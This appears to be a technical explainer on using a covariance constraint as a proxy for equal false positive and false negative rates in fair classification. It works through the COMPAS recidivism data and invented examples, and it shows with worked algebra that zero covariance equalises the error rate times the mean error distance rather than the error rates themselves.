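# Covariance constraints as a proxy for equal error rates in fair classification

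## What are equal error rates, and why are they hard to train for?

Fair classification is the branch of machine learning that studies how automated decisions about people affect different social groups. A binary classifier sorts people into two classes, positive and negative, such as defendants it predicts will reoffend and those it predicts will not. It learns its rule from past cases with known outcomes, and it makes mistakes on new ones. One group can bear more of those mistakes than another even if nobody intended it, so a widely used standard of fairness requires equal error rates across groups. Anyone who has the outcomes can check this with a few divisions, but building it into training is much harder. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017) therefore proposed constraining a covariance instead, in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*.

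### Scores, errors and the COMPAS data

The classifiers represent each person as a list of numbers x, such as age and number of prior offences, and training finds a matching list of weights, theta. A linear model computes a score, the weighted sum theta·x, and puts the person in the positive class if the score is zero or more and in the negative class otherwise. The points with a score of exactly zero form the decision boundary. The score is called the signed distance, d, because its sign gives the side of the boundary and its size grows with distance from it. (Strictly, theta·x is a distance only after division by the length of theta, a step these papers omit.) Logistic regression, the model used in most of the experiments, turns d into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−d)), so cutting at a score of zero means cutting at a probability of one half.

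Training chooses the weights that minimise a loss, which penalises scores that disagree with the known outcomes. For logistic regression the loss is convex, or roughly bowl-shaped, so a computer can reach the bottom by repeatedly stepping downhill.

Much of the debate about error rates has used data from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10 based on 137 questions. The news organisation ProPublica compiled records of people the tool had screened in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and found out which of them reoffended within two years. Zafar and colleagues kept the 5,278 defendants who were black or white. They trained their own logistic regression instead of using the COMPAS score. Its five features were age band, gender, race, number of prior offences and degree of the charge. A positive prediction here is the bad outcome, a prediction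 that the person will reoffend.

Race is the sensitive attribute, z, coded 0 or 1. The base rate of a group is the share of its members whose true label is positive. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of true negatives whom the classifier calls positive, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of true positives whom it calls negative. With no fairness constraint, and averaged over five random splits into training and test halves, the regression was right 66.8% of the time and erred like this:

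| Group | People | Reoffended (base rate) | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 3,175 | 1,661 (52%) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| White | 2,103 | 822 (39%) | 0.17 | 0.61 |

If those rates held over the whole dataset, the model would wrongly predict reoffending for about 530 of the 1,514 black defendants who did not reoffend, and about 218 of the 1,281 white defendants who did not. The opposite mistake favours white defendants, because the model misses three in five of those who did reoffend, compared with fewer than one in three of the black defendants who did.

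Which of the two rates matters more depends on whom the error harms. Before a trial, a false positive can keep a harmless person in jail, so one might insist on equal FPRs and tolerate some difference in FNRs. In lending, where positive means "will repay", a false negative denies a loan to someone who would have repaid it. Zafar and colleagues also define error rates that divide by the number of predictions instead of the number of true labels, such as the share of flagged people who did not reoffend, but they could not fit those into their method.

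### Three notions of unfairness

People may call a classifier unfair because of disparate treatment, disparate impact or unequal error rates. Disparate treatment occurs when the decision changes with the sensitive attribute although everything else about the person stays the same. Disparate impact is a difference between groups in the rate of positive decisions, whatever the true labels. Zafar and colleagues coined the name "disparate mistreatment" for unequal error rates. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) uses "equalized odds" for the condition that both FPR and FNR match across groups, and "equal opportunity" for the weaker condition that only FNR must match. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) treats equalized odds and the absence of disparate mistreatment as the same thing.

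A classifier can easily satisfy one of the three notions while violating another. Zafar and colleagues imagine six pedestrians, three men and three women, and three classifiers that decide whom the police should stop on suspicion of carrying a weapon. The clues are a bulge in the clothing and being near a crime scene. Two of the men and two of the women are armed.

| Classifier | Share stopped, men / women | FPR, men / women | FNR, men / women | Same clues, different decision? |
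|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1.00 / 0.67 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.0 / 0.5 | No |
| C2 | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.0 / 1.0 | 0.0 / 0.5 | Yes |
| C3 | 0.67 / 0.67 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.5 / 0.5 | Yes |

C1 ignores gender but still produces both disparate impact and disparate mistreatment. C3 has equal stop rates and equal error rates, but it gets them by stopping a woman and letting a man go when both have a bulge and neither is near a crime scene. Equal error rates therefore don't prevent disparate treatment, so a designer who also wants to avoid disparate treatment has to require that separately.

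As to when each notion applies, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Constraints*, draw the line at the quality of the labels. Where past decisions were themselves biased, as they may be in hiring or lending, nobody can say which of them were errors, and equal rates of positive decisions are the more sensible target. Where the truth is available, they prefer equal error rates, because forcing equal outcomes can then penalise qualified people. Hardt and colleagues press the same point with the perfect classifier. On the COMPAS data a flawless predictor would flag 52% of black and 39% of white defendants. That counts as disparate impact, though it wrongs no one through error, while its error rates are all zero and therefore equal. (The actual regression, by the rates in the first table, flags about 53% and 26%.)

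The distinction is less clear in the Broward County data. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) describes recidivism as future arrest, but arrests depend on where the police look as well as on who offends. If the labels are biased, equal error rates measured against them are biased too.

Equal error rates can also conflict with making predictions equally reliable across groups. A risk score is calibrated within each group if, for example, 60% of the people in each group who score 0.6 turn out positive. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a calibrated score can also give both groups the same average score among people who turn out positive, and the same average among those who turn out negative, only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed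 that for yes-or-no decisions, when base rates differ and the classifier is imperfect, FPR or FNR must differ between groups if positive predictions are equally reliable in both.

### Why a direct limit on the error rates is awkward

Suppose the designer has settled on equal FPRs. The obvious plan is to write the goal straight into training:

minimise the loss L(theta), subject to |FPR(z = 0) − FPR(z = 1)| ≤ ε,

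with ε a small tolerance. This is a direct constraint. The trouble lies in what an FPR looks like as a function of the weights. For each group it is

FPR = (1/n) × the sum, over the group's n true negatives, of 1[theta·x ≥ 0],

where the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Every term is a step.

A small change to the weights almost never moves anyone across the decision boundary, so the error rate stays the same. Its slope is therefore zero nearly everywhere, and gradient descent has no information about which way to adjust the weights. When someone does cross, the rate jumps, and its slope is undefined at that point. In the full COMPAS data, the jump is 1/1,281 for a white defendant and 1/1,514 for a black one.

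Equal error rates are also hard to train for because the constraint is non-convex. Suppose there is one person in each group, A and B, and both have negative true labels. Under one set of weights A scores −1 and B scores −3, so the classifier clears both and the gap in FPR is zero. Under a second set A scores 3 and B scores 1, so the classifier flags both and the gap is again zero. Halfway between the two sets of weights the scores are also halfway, 1 for A and −1 for B. The classifier then flags A and clears B, and the gap is 1, the largest possible. The acceptable classifiers therefore don't form a convex set that an optimiser can search safely, since a classifier halfway between two acceptable ones can be very unfair.

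The tolerance ε is needed because two groups' error rates may be able to match exactly only at 0 or 1. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, point out that if one group has two people with a given true label and the other has three, the first group's rate must be 0, 1/2 or 1 and the second's 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Larger groups do not always help. In the full COMPAS data, the FPRs of black and white defendants have denominators of 1,514 and 1,281, which share no common factor greater than 1, so these rates too can match exactly only at 0 or 1. Even an exact match on the training sample would almost never carry over exactly to the population.

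Zafar and colleagues said only that training directly for equal error rates seems difficult, in 2017. Woodworth and colleagues proved that learning a binary classifier with equal error rates is computationally hard in general, and they also turned to a weaker condition that an algorithm can handle. Their proof concerns the worst case, so it does not rule out decent approximate solutions on ordinary data.

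The usual solution is to replace the step with a surrogate, a function with a usable slope. Two common choices, both in *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* (2023), are the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−at)), which smooths the jump at t = 0, and the hinge max(0, t + 1), which stays on or above the step. The algorithm in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021) also uses a sigmoid when it needs a gradient. Each surrogate changes what the constraint measures. Under the hinge, a person whose true label is negative and whose score is 4 contributes 5, as much as five such people exactly on the boundary, whereas the FPR counts every false positive equally. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018) warn in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* that training on relaxed constraints like these can overshoot the original constraint or fail to meet it.

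### Changing the data, the training or the decisions

The 2019 paper by Zafar and colleagues sorts fairness methods by the stage at which a designer intervenes. Pre-processing alters the data before training, for instance by relabelling or duplicating some people's records, or by changing features until they no longer reveal the sensitive attribute. Any classifier can then be trained on the altered data, but because the changes aren't tailored to a particular classifier, the loss of accuracy is hard to predict and some unfairness may remain on new data. In-processing, which includes the covariance method, adds a constraint or penalty to the training itself. Post-processing keeps the trained classifier's scores but changes how they are turned into decisions.

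The best-known post-processing method, from Hardt and colleagues, avoids the difficulty with gradients by choosing a separate cut-off for each group on a score that has already been trained. It uses each group's ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate (1 − FNR) against the FPR as the cut-off moves from the top of the scale to the bottom. The curve shows every trade-off available for that group with that score. To equalise FNRs alone, the method picks one true positive rate and gives each group the cut-off that achieves it. To equalise FPRs, it picks one FPR instead. On the COMPAS data, this would mean a higher cut-off for black defendants, a lower one for white defendants, or both.

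Equalising both rates is harder because the two groups must then land on the same point of the plot, and their curves may not cross except at the corners where the classifier flags everybody or nobody. Hardt and colleagues solve this by randomising some decisions. A group may have two cut-offs, with people above the upper one classified as positive, people below the lower one as negative, and people in between as positive with a fixed probability. Mixing two points of a curve in this way can reach any point on the straight line between them, so each group can also reach the region under its curve, and the two groups' regions overlap. The best point they share lies on whichever boundary is lower there, so the group that the score predicts less well limits how low the error rates can be for both.

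Hardt and colleagues prove that if the original score is the best possible estimate of each person's probability of being positive, the corrected classifier is also the best possible among those with equal error rates. Real scores fall short of that, and how much accuracy this loses depends on the case. Woodworth and colleagues give a family of examples where the loss is large. In one, half the population is positive, group membership matches the true label 90% of the time, and a single other feature matches it 80% of the time. A classifier trained only for accuracy uses group membership and ignores the feature. No choice of cut-offs can then recover the feature's information, so the only fair correction is to give everyone the same decision, which is right half the time. A classifier that used the feature alone would have had equal error rates and been right 80% of the time. They conclude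 that fairness has to be built in during training.

Zafar and colleagues' more practical objection is that group-specific cut-offs require the decision-maker to know each person's group when making the decision, which is impossible where nobody has recorded it and may be unlawful where the law forbids disparate treatment. A training constraint needs z only while the weights are being fitted, provided the designer keeps z out of the features. In their COMPAS experiments, Zafar and colleagues included race as one of the five features, and it was available at decision time to all the methods they compared there.

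## How does the covariance constraint stand in for equal error rates?

Zafar and colleagues needed a constraint that a gradient-based optimiser could handle and that kept group membership out of the final decisions. Their first paper, at AISTATS 2017, dealt only with disparate impact and limited the covariance between the sensitive attribute and the classifier's score. Their WWW paper of the same year applied the idea to error rates by counting only the scores of misclassified people. In the 2019 journal version, they changed how the formula averages those scores.

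### Limiting the covariance of group and score

Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. If people in group 1 tend to have higher scores than people in group 0, z and d have a positive covariance. Zafar and colleagues estimate it from the N people in the training data as

Cov(z, d) = (1/N) × the sum, over everyone, of (z − z̄)·d,

where z̄ is the mean of z, which is simply the share of people in group 1. (The textbook formula also subtracts the mean of d from each score, but that changes nothing here, because the differences z − z̄ add up to zero.) This is the linear covariance proxy.

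An example with eight invented people is enough to work through the formulas. The true label, y, is +1 for positive and −1 for negative, as in the papers.

| Person | Group z | True label y | Score d | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1 | −2 | Correct |
| B | 0 | −1 | 1 | False positive |
| C | 0 | −1 | −1 | Correct |
| D | 0 | +1 | 2 | Correct |
| E | 1 | −1 | 3 | False positive |
| F | 1 | −1 | −1 | Correct |
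| G | 1 | +1 | −1 | False negative |
| H | 1 | +1 | 4 | Correct |

Half of them are in group 1, so z̄ is 1/2. Each score is therefore multiplied by +1/2 in group 1 and by −1/2 in group 0. The scores add up to 5 in group 1 and 0 in group 0, so the covariance is (1/8)(5/2 − 0) = 0.3125.

For groups of any sizes N0 and N1, the two weights are N0/N and −N1/N, and the formula simplifies to

Cov(z, d) = (N0·N1/N²) × (mean score in group 1 − mean score in group 0).

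Limiting the covariance therefore limits the difference between the groups' mean scores. In the example, the difference is 1.25 and the covariance is 1/4 of that. In the full COMPAS data, the covariance is 0.24 times the difference, so a covariance of at most c lets the mean scores differ by up to about 4.2c. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, note that the proxy is equivalent to a linear surrogate, which replaces the step function with the score itself. A rate of positive decisions counts H as 1 and A as 0, but the proxy uses their scores, 4 and −2, instead.

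The training problem is then

minimise the loss L(theta), subject to −c ≤ Cov(z, d) ≤ c,

where c is the covariance threshold. In a linear model d is theta·x, so the covariance is just a weighted sum of the entries of theta. The two limits confine the weights to a slab between two parallel planes. A slab is convex, so if the loss is convex too, a standard solver can find the best weights that satisfy the constraint. Zafar and colleagues also point out that the resulting trade-off is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other weights have a lower loss without a larger covariance.

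The constraint is convex because d is linear in theta, and a linear function stays linear whatever its multiplier. The paper's stated reason, that d is convex in theta, would not be enough by itself, because z − z̄ is negative for everyone in group 0, and a negative multiple of a convex function is concave. The linearity argument also works for nonlinear support vector machines, which can draw curved boundaries, because their scores are linear in the numbers that training adjusts.

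The AISTATS paper targeted the "80% rule", a test of disparate impact that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supports. Under this rule, the share of positive decisions in one group should be at least 80% of the share in the other. That ratio is as hard to optimise as an error rate, but mean scores change smoothly, and a group with many more positive decisions plausibly also has a higher mean score.

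Equal rates of positive decisions in both groups do not guarantee a covariance close to zero, although Zafar and colleagues state that they do in a large enough sample. In the table, two of the four people in each group receive a positive decision, so there is no disparate impact, yet the covariance is 0.31. It would still be 0.31 in a dataset with a thousand copies of each person. Zafar and colleagues add in 2019 that a covariance close to zero does not guarantee equal rates, which is why they call the covariance a proxy.

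### Counting only the misclassified people

The linear proxy contains no true labels, so it cannot separate a group with many deserved positive decisions from a group with many false positives. For error rates, Zafar and colleagues replace the score d with

g = min(0, y·d).

The product y·d is positive when the score is on the correct side of the boundary and negative when it is on the wrong side. So g is zero for every correct decision, and for a mistake it is minus the person's distance from the boundary. To isolate one kind of mistake, they multiply by a mask that depends on the true label:

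- for false positives, g = min(0, ((1 − y)/2)·y·d);
- for false negatives, g = min(0, ((1 + y)/2)·y·d).

The fraction (1 − y)/2 is 1 for a true negative and 0 for a true positive, so the first version is zero for everyone except false positives. The second does the same for false negatives. The error covariance proxy is then

Cov(z, g) = (1/N) × the sum, over everyone, of (z − z̄)·g,

and training again keeps it between −c and c.

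In the table the false positives are B, with g = −1, and E, with g = −3. Their covariance is

(1/8) × [(−1/2)(−1) + (1/2)(−3)] = −0.125.

Because g is never positive, the minus sign means that false positives weigh more heavily in group 1. In this case, the actual FPR is also higher in group 1 (1/2, compared with 1/3 in group 0). G is the only false negative, so the false-negative covariance is (1/8)(1/2)(−1) = −0.0625.

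Without a mask, the covariance is −0.1875, the sum of these two figures. Zafar and colleagues use that version for the overall error rate. It would be a poor choice for matching both FPR and FNR, because disparities in opposite directions can cancel. This could happen on the COMPAS data, where black defendants have the higher FPR and white defendants the higher FNR. The WWW paper instead applies a separate constraint for each kind of mistake.

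The covariance gives the optimiser a usable slope. Suppose a change in the weights lowers E's score from 3 to 2 and leaves the other scores unchanged. E is still a false positive, so the FPR of group 1 is still 1/2, but the covariance moves toward zero, from −0.125 to −0.0625. Each false positive contributes −(z − z̄)·x/N to the slope with respect to theta, and correctly classified people contribute nothing. The slope therefore shows which way to turn the boundary to shrink one group's mistakes relative to the other's.

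In the terms of the previous section, this surrogate is a hinge that starts to rise exactly at the decision boundary, because −g equals max(0, d) for an example whose true label is negative.

### Averaging over the true negatives

The 2017 formula divides by N and takes z̄ over everybody, including people whose true label is positive and who can never be false positives. An FPR has only true negatives in its denominator. In 2019 Zafar and colleagues brought the covariance into line with this:

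Cov(z, g) for false positives = (1/N⁻) × the sum, over the true negatives, of (z − z̄)·g,

where N⁻ is the number of true negatives and z̄ is now the share of group 1 among them. The table has five true negatives, two of them in group 1, so z̄ is 0.4 and the covariance becomes

(1/5) × [(−0.4)(−1) + (0.6)(−3)] = −0.28.

Their reason is that the older formula would not fully remove disparate mistreatment when the groups' base rates differ. Yao and colleagues show this by setting every distance to 1. A zero covariance under the 2017 formula then equalises false positives as a share of the whole group instead of as a share of its actual negatives.

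The published code differs from the 2017 paper on this point. The Python package fairensics, which wraps the code Zafar and colleagues released, averages the false positive term over people whose true label is negative and the false negative term over people whose true label is positive, as in the 2019 version. The 2017 paper describes its experiments using the formula that averages over everyone, but the code that produced them may have used the other formula. Implementing the 2017 formula therefore gives a different constraint from running the package, and the same value of c has a different effect in each.

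The wrapper computes the threshold as the difference between two stored numbers, one per group. If a user supplies a single number, the wrapper stores it for both groups, so the threshold and the solver's target covariance are zero whatever number the user chose. To set any other threshold, the user has to supply the pair of numbers directly.

The method does not cover error rates that divide by the number of predictions, because the classifier's decisions determine who is included in the average, so the size of each group changes with the weights. Zafar and colleagues say that a covariance for such rates is easy to define but not easy to turn into a constraint their solver can handle.

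### Solving the problem by repeated approximation

The error proxy has a slope, but unlike the linear proxy, it isn't convex. Suppose B and E come from different groups and both have negative true labels, and consider two new sets of weights. Under the first, B scores −3 and E scores −1, so both decisions are correct and the covariance is zero. Under the second, both score 2, so the errors are equal and the covariance is again zero. Averaging the two sets of weights gives B a score of −0.5 and E a score of 0.5. Only E is then a false positive, and the covariance is −0.125. The weights that meet a tight threshold therefore don't form a convex set.

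They do have a structure that a solver can exploit. Write T0 for the total distance of group 0's misclassified people from the boundary, and T1 for the same total in group 1. With z coded 0 or 1, the sum in the 2017 formula splits by group, and the constraint becomes

−c ≤ (N1/N²)·T0 − (N0/N²)·T1 ≤ c.

Each total is convex in theta because each person's term, max(0, −y·theta·x), is the larger of two linear functions. The middle of the constraint is therefore one convex function minus another.

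For a linear score, g is concave because it is the smaller of two linear functions, though the papers call it convex in reaching this point. For example, g is −2 when y·d is −2 and 0 when y·d is 2, and at the midpoint it is 0, which is above the average of −1. The error does not change the result, because the two groups enter the sum with opposite signs, which gives a difference of convex functions whether g is convex or concave.

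*Disciplined Convex-Concave Programming* (Shen, Diamond and colleagues, 2016) describes a general procedure for problems of this kind and a Python package, DCCP, that implements it. "Disciplined" refers to rules for writing a problem so that the software can verify which parts are convex. The upper limit is not convex because it subtracts T1, and subtracting a convex function leaves a concave one. The procedure replaces T1 with a linear function, its tangent at the current weights, which makes the limit convex. It does the same to T0 in the lower limit.

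For this constraint, the tangent is the sum of the signed distances from the boundary, under the new weights, of the people in the group whom the current weights misclassify. It includes those people even if the new weights would classify them correctly. In the table, E is the only false positive in group 1, so in a constraint on false positives the tangent to T1 is E's score. If new weights gave E a score of −1, the tangent would be −1, although the true total would be 0 if no one else were misclassified. If they raised F's score to 2, F would add 2 to the true total and nothing to the tangent. The tangent is never larger than the true total, so any weights that satisfy the approximate limits also satisfy the real ones.

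The full procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose starting weights and a small penalty, tau.
2. Replace the troublesome total in each limit with its tangent at the current weights.
3. Solve the resulting convex problem. The solver may exceed a limit, but it pays tau times the excess on top of the loss.
4. Multiply tau by a fixed factor greater than 1, up to some maximum, and return to step 2 with the new weights, until a stopping rule applies.

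By default, fairensics first trains the classifier with no fairness constraint and starts from those weights. It sets tau to 0.005, multiplies it by 1.2 each round, and runs at most 50 rounds.

As a result, the designer loses two guarantees. One is that the answer is the best available. Shen and colleagues call the procedure a heuristic for finding a local optimum, a solution that small changes cannot improve, and say its result generally depends on the starting point. The final classifier may therefore satisfy the constraint but have a higher loss than another classifier that is equally fair by the same measure. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge this in both versions of the method, and in 2019 they note that the trade-off between loss and covariance is no longer guaranteed to be Pareto optimal.

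Shen and colleagues compared their procedure with a global solver on a different problem, recovering a string of 100 plus and minus ones from noisy measurements. The two had very similar error rates, averaged over ten instances at each noise level, and the global solver needed considerably more computation. This is encouraging, but the problem has little in common with fair classification. A simple precaution is to run the procedure from several random starting points, which the DCCP package allows, and keep the solution with the lowest loss among those that meet the constraint.

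The designer also can no longer be sure that the constraint holds when the solver stops. The penalty only discourages violations, and if tau is still small at the end, a solution that violates the constraint may have a lower penalized loss than one that satisfies it. With the defaults in fairensics, tau reaches only about 38 by the fiftieth round, although the permitted maximum is ten billion. The package checks each constraint after training and, if one has failed, warns the user and suggests a larger tau. The constraint can always be met, because weights of zero give everyone a score of zero, which satisfies any threshold. A failure must therefore come from the penalty, the stopping rule or the solver's numerical precision. A user who ignores the warning may wrongly attribute the resulting gap to the proxy.

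The linear proxy also works in reverse. An employer can decide how much extra loss to accept and then minimise the covariance within that limit. Zafar and colleagues designed this for a clause in US discrimination law that excuses some disparate impact as a business necessity. In 2019 they said that standard convex-concave solvers did not support the same reversal for the error proxy. That looks too pessimistic, because one can minimise an extra variable t while requiring the covariance to lie between −t and t, and a problem in that form fits the procedure of Shen and colleagues.

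### Using group membership only in training

It would be simpler to choose a separate cut-off for each group, as Hardt and colleagues do, but that is disparate treatment. Zafar and colleagues wanted to avoid both disparate treatment and unequal outcomes. Removing z from the features prevents disparate treatment, but it does not by itself make the groups' outcomes equal, because other features, such as the number of prior offences, may be correlated with group membership and so lead to unequal predictions.

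The covariance constraint lets the designer aim for equal error rates without using the sensitive attribute z as an input to the classifier. In the training problem, z appears only in the constraint, as the multiplier z − z̄, where z̄ is the mean of z. The trained classifier applies the same weights to everyone. The fairensics package removes the sensitive attribute from the features before both training and prediction.

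The constraint can do much more when z is among the features. In a linear model, a weight on z adds the same amount to every score in group 1, which has the same effect as giving that group its own cut-off. The COMPAS experiments in the WWW paper included race as a feature, so they let the method do part of what Hardt and colleagues do after training. Without z, the method can move one group's scores relative to the other's only by changing the weights on features that differ between the groups, and those changes affect everyone who has the same features.

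The claim that the method avoids disparate treatment is open to question. No decision depends on z once x is known, but the designer chose the weights using everyone's group membership, and the constraint works by adjusting the weights on features correlated with z. Zafar and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that the legal doctrine also covers a decision-maker who deliberately uses a correlated feature, such as location, to disadvantage a group, but they limit their definition to explicit use of the sensitive attribute. The method avoids disparate treatment under that definition, but a court might also consider the designer's reasons for changing the weights, which the definition leaves out.

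In principle, the same approach extends to several attributes. The designer adds a constraint for each one, and converts an attribute with more than two values into a set of yes-or-no attributes, each with its own constraint. Separate constraints on race and gender could still leave a combination such as black women worse off, so Zafar and colleagues suggest adding a constraint for every combination. If a sensitive attribute has more than two values, however, the wrapped code for error rates stops with an error because that case has not been implemented.

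## What does zero covariance actually make equal?

Even when the error covariance on the training data is exactly zero, the groups' error rates can still differ, because the covariance also depends on how far misclassified people are from the decision boundary. Zero covariance means that the product of the error rate and the mean error distance, m, is the same for both groups, where m is the average distance of a group's misclassified people from the boundary.

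### Error rate times distance

The 2019 formula for false positives averages over the true negatives. If s0 and s1 are the shares of the true negatives in group 0 and group 1, the mean z̄ is s1, so the multiplier z − z̄ is −s1 for everyone in group 0 and s0 for everyone in group 1. Only false positives contribute, and for each one g is minus its distance from the boundary.

The false positives of group 0 make up a fraction s0·FPR0 of all true negatives, and their average distance is m0. Their contribution is (−s1)·(−m0)·s0·FPR0. By the same reasoning, group 1 contributes s0·(−m1)·s1·FPR1. Together,

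Cov(z, g) = s0·s1·(FPR0·m0 − FPR1·m1).

Five of the eight invented people are actual negatives. Three of these are in group 0, with one false positive at distance 1, and two are in group 1, with one false positive at distance 3. The formula gives 0.6 × 0.4 × (1/3 × 1 − 1/2 × 3) = −0.28, the same value as before. The identity for false negatives is the same, with actual positives in place of actual negatives.

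Zero covariance therefore means that FPR0·m0 = FPR1·m1. Suppose each group has 100 people whose true label is negative. The classifier flags 10 of them in group 0, all at distance 2, and 20 in group 1, all at distance 1. Both products are 0.2, so the covariance is zero and the classifier satisfies even the strictest threshold, although the FPRs are 10% and 20%.

In logistic regression, a score of 2 corresponds to a predicted probability of 88%, and a score of 1 to 73%. The constraint gives one mistake at a score of 2 the same weight as two mistakes at a score of 1. That might be reasonable if a judge saw the probability and treated people more harshly when it was higher. If the classifier only outputs yes or no, all 30 people suffer the same wrong decision, and group 1 has twice as many of them.

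Yao and colleagues call this kind of discrepancy the "surrogate-fairness gap": the true difference between the groups minus the difference measured by the surrogate. They derive it for rates of positive decisions, and the same algebra works for false positives:

FPR0 − FPR1 = (FPR0·m0 − FPR1·m1) + [FPR0·(1 − m0) − FPR1·(1 − m1)].

Training controls only the first part. In the example, the first part is zero, so the square bracket, −0.1, is the whole gap. In *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) likewise warn that a model satisfying a relaxed constraint "can be surprisingly unfair".

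The substitution causes the same problem outside error rates. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) applies it to rates of positive decisions, replacing the count with min(0, d). Only people below the boundary then contribute, so a zero difference means that the rate of negative decisions multiplied by the rejected people's mean distance from the boundary is the same in each group.

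### Adding up the stricter cut-offs

The product of rate and distance can also be read as an area under a curve. Let FPR(t) be the share of a group's true negatives who score above t, which is the FPR the group would have if the cut-off were t instead of zero. A true negative with a score of 3 is a false positive at every cut-off from 0 up to 3, a stretch of length 3. Adding up FPR(t) over all these cut-offs therefore recovers the distances:

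FPR·m = the integral of FPR(t) from t = 0 to infinity.

Zero covariance makes this area equal in the two groups. But the decisions depend only on the cut-off at zero, and one group can have a higher false positive rate than the other there, offset by a lower rate than the other's at stricter cut-offs.

This can happen with quite ordinary scores. Suppose the true negatives in group 0 have normally distributed scores with mean −2 and standard deviation 2, and those in group 1 have mean −0.61 and standard deviation 1. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the area is σ·φ(μ/σ) + μ·Φ(μ/σ), where φ is the standard normal density and Φ the probability of falling below a given value. It comes to about 0.167 for both groups, so the covariance is zero, but the rates are far apart:

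| Cut-off | FPR, group 0 | FPR, group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the one in use) | 15.9% | 27.2% |
| 0.5 | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| 1 | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.5% |

Group 1 has many false positives just over the boundary, at a mean distance of 0.61. Group 0 has fewer, but their mean distance is 1.05. Whenever both groups' scores are normally distributed and the covariance is zero, the group with the narrower spread has the higher false positive rate.

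### Equal rates with a non-zero covariance

Zafar and colleagues state in 2017 that a classifier with equal error rates will have an error covariance close to zero, and they repeat the claim in 2019 with the condition that the training set is large enough. The identity shows that the claim is wrong. If both groups have the same FPR, the covariance is s0·s1·FPR·(m0 − m1), which is zero only if the mean error distances match or there are no false positives. For example, if each group has 100 actual negatives and 20 of them are false positives, at distance 1 in group 0 and distance 3 in group 1, the covariance is −0.1.

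A larger sample does not help. Suppose the scores of the true negatives are normal, with mean −2 and standard deviation 2 in group 0, and mean −1 and standard deviation 1 in group 1. Both means are one standard deviation below the boundary, so both FPRs are 15.9%. With equally many true negatives in each group, the population covariance is about 0.02, so more data only brings the estimate closer to 0.02, not zero.

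This classifier therefore violates a covariance threshold of zero, although its FPRs are equal. Raising every score in group 1 by 0.39, which a weight on z can do, would satisfy the constraint but produce the classifier in the table above, with unequal FPRs of 16% and 27%. Lowering group 0's scores instead would reduce its FPR to about 9% and leave group 1's at 16%.

The claim would be correct if the groups had equal FPRs at every cut-off, because the two areas would then be equal too. That is a much stronger requirement. Woodworth and colleagues point out that, for most distributions, a linear score can match both error rates across groups at every cut-off only if it gives everyone the same value.

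The 2019 paper acknowledges only that zero covariance does not guarantee equal rates. Other researchers have adopted the claim that equal rates imply a covariance near zero. For example, *Fair Meta-Learning For Few-Shot Classification* (2020) repeats the claim for the linear proxy.

### The base-rate error in the 2017 formula

The 2017 formula averages over everyone, which brings the base rates into the identity. Let p0 and p1 be the groups' shares of the whole dataset and b0 and b1 their base rates. The false-positive covariance is then

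Cov(z, g) = p0·p1·[(1 − b0)·FPR0·m0 − (1 − b1)·FPR1·m1].

Zero covariance makes the product of three quantities equal across groups: the false positive rate, the share of people who are actually negative, and the mean error distance. Even if the groups have the same mean error distance, the group with the higher base rate has the higher false positive rate.

In the COMPAS data, 47.7% of black defendants and 60.9% of white defendants did not reoffend. With equal error distances and zero covariance, the FPR for black defendants would be 0.609/0.477, or about 1.28, times the FPR for white defendants. If the white rate were 20%, the black rate would be nearly 26%. For false negatives, the relevant factor is the reoffending rate, and the FNR for white defendants would be about 1.34 times that for black defendants. Both distortions favour white defendants, as the unconstrained classifier did, so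 on these data the 2017 formula would not fully remove the original disparity. The distortions could cancel only by chance, for instance if black defendants' false positives were on average 1.28 times as far from the boundary as white defendants'.

The synthetic experiments in the 2017 paper could not have exposed the problem. Zafar and colleagues drew 2,500 people for each combination of group and label, so both groups had a base rate of 50% and the extra factors cancelled.

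The 2019 correction by Zafar and colleagues removes the factors 1 − b0 and 1 − b1 but leaves m0 and m1, which the 2019 paper does not discuss.

### When zero covariance does mean equal rates

With the corrected formula, and as long as both groups have some false positives, zero covariance gives equal FPRs exactly when the groups' mean error distances are equal. A designer can check this only after training, because the distances depend on the weights. It is more useful to know which kinds of data guarantee equal distances.

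Suppose one group's FPR is at least as high as the other's at every cut-off from zero upward. The areas under the two FPR curves can then be equal only if the curves coincide, which would make the rates at zero equal too. So the groups' rates at zero can differ despite zero covariance only if the curves cross, as they do between cut-offs of 0.5 and 1 in the table.

If the true negatives' scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation in both groups, the group with the higher mean has the higher FPR at every cut-off. Zero covariance then makes the means equal, and therefore the FPRs. Equal FPRs also imply zero covariance, so the claim by Zafar and colleagues is correct in this case. The same holds for other distributions if the two groups' scores differ only by a shift and some true negatives in each group score above zero. For equal FNRs, the same condition must hold among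 the true positives.

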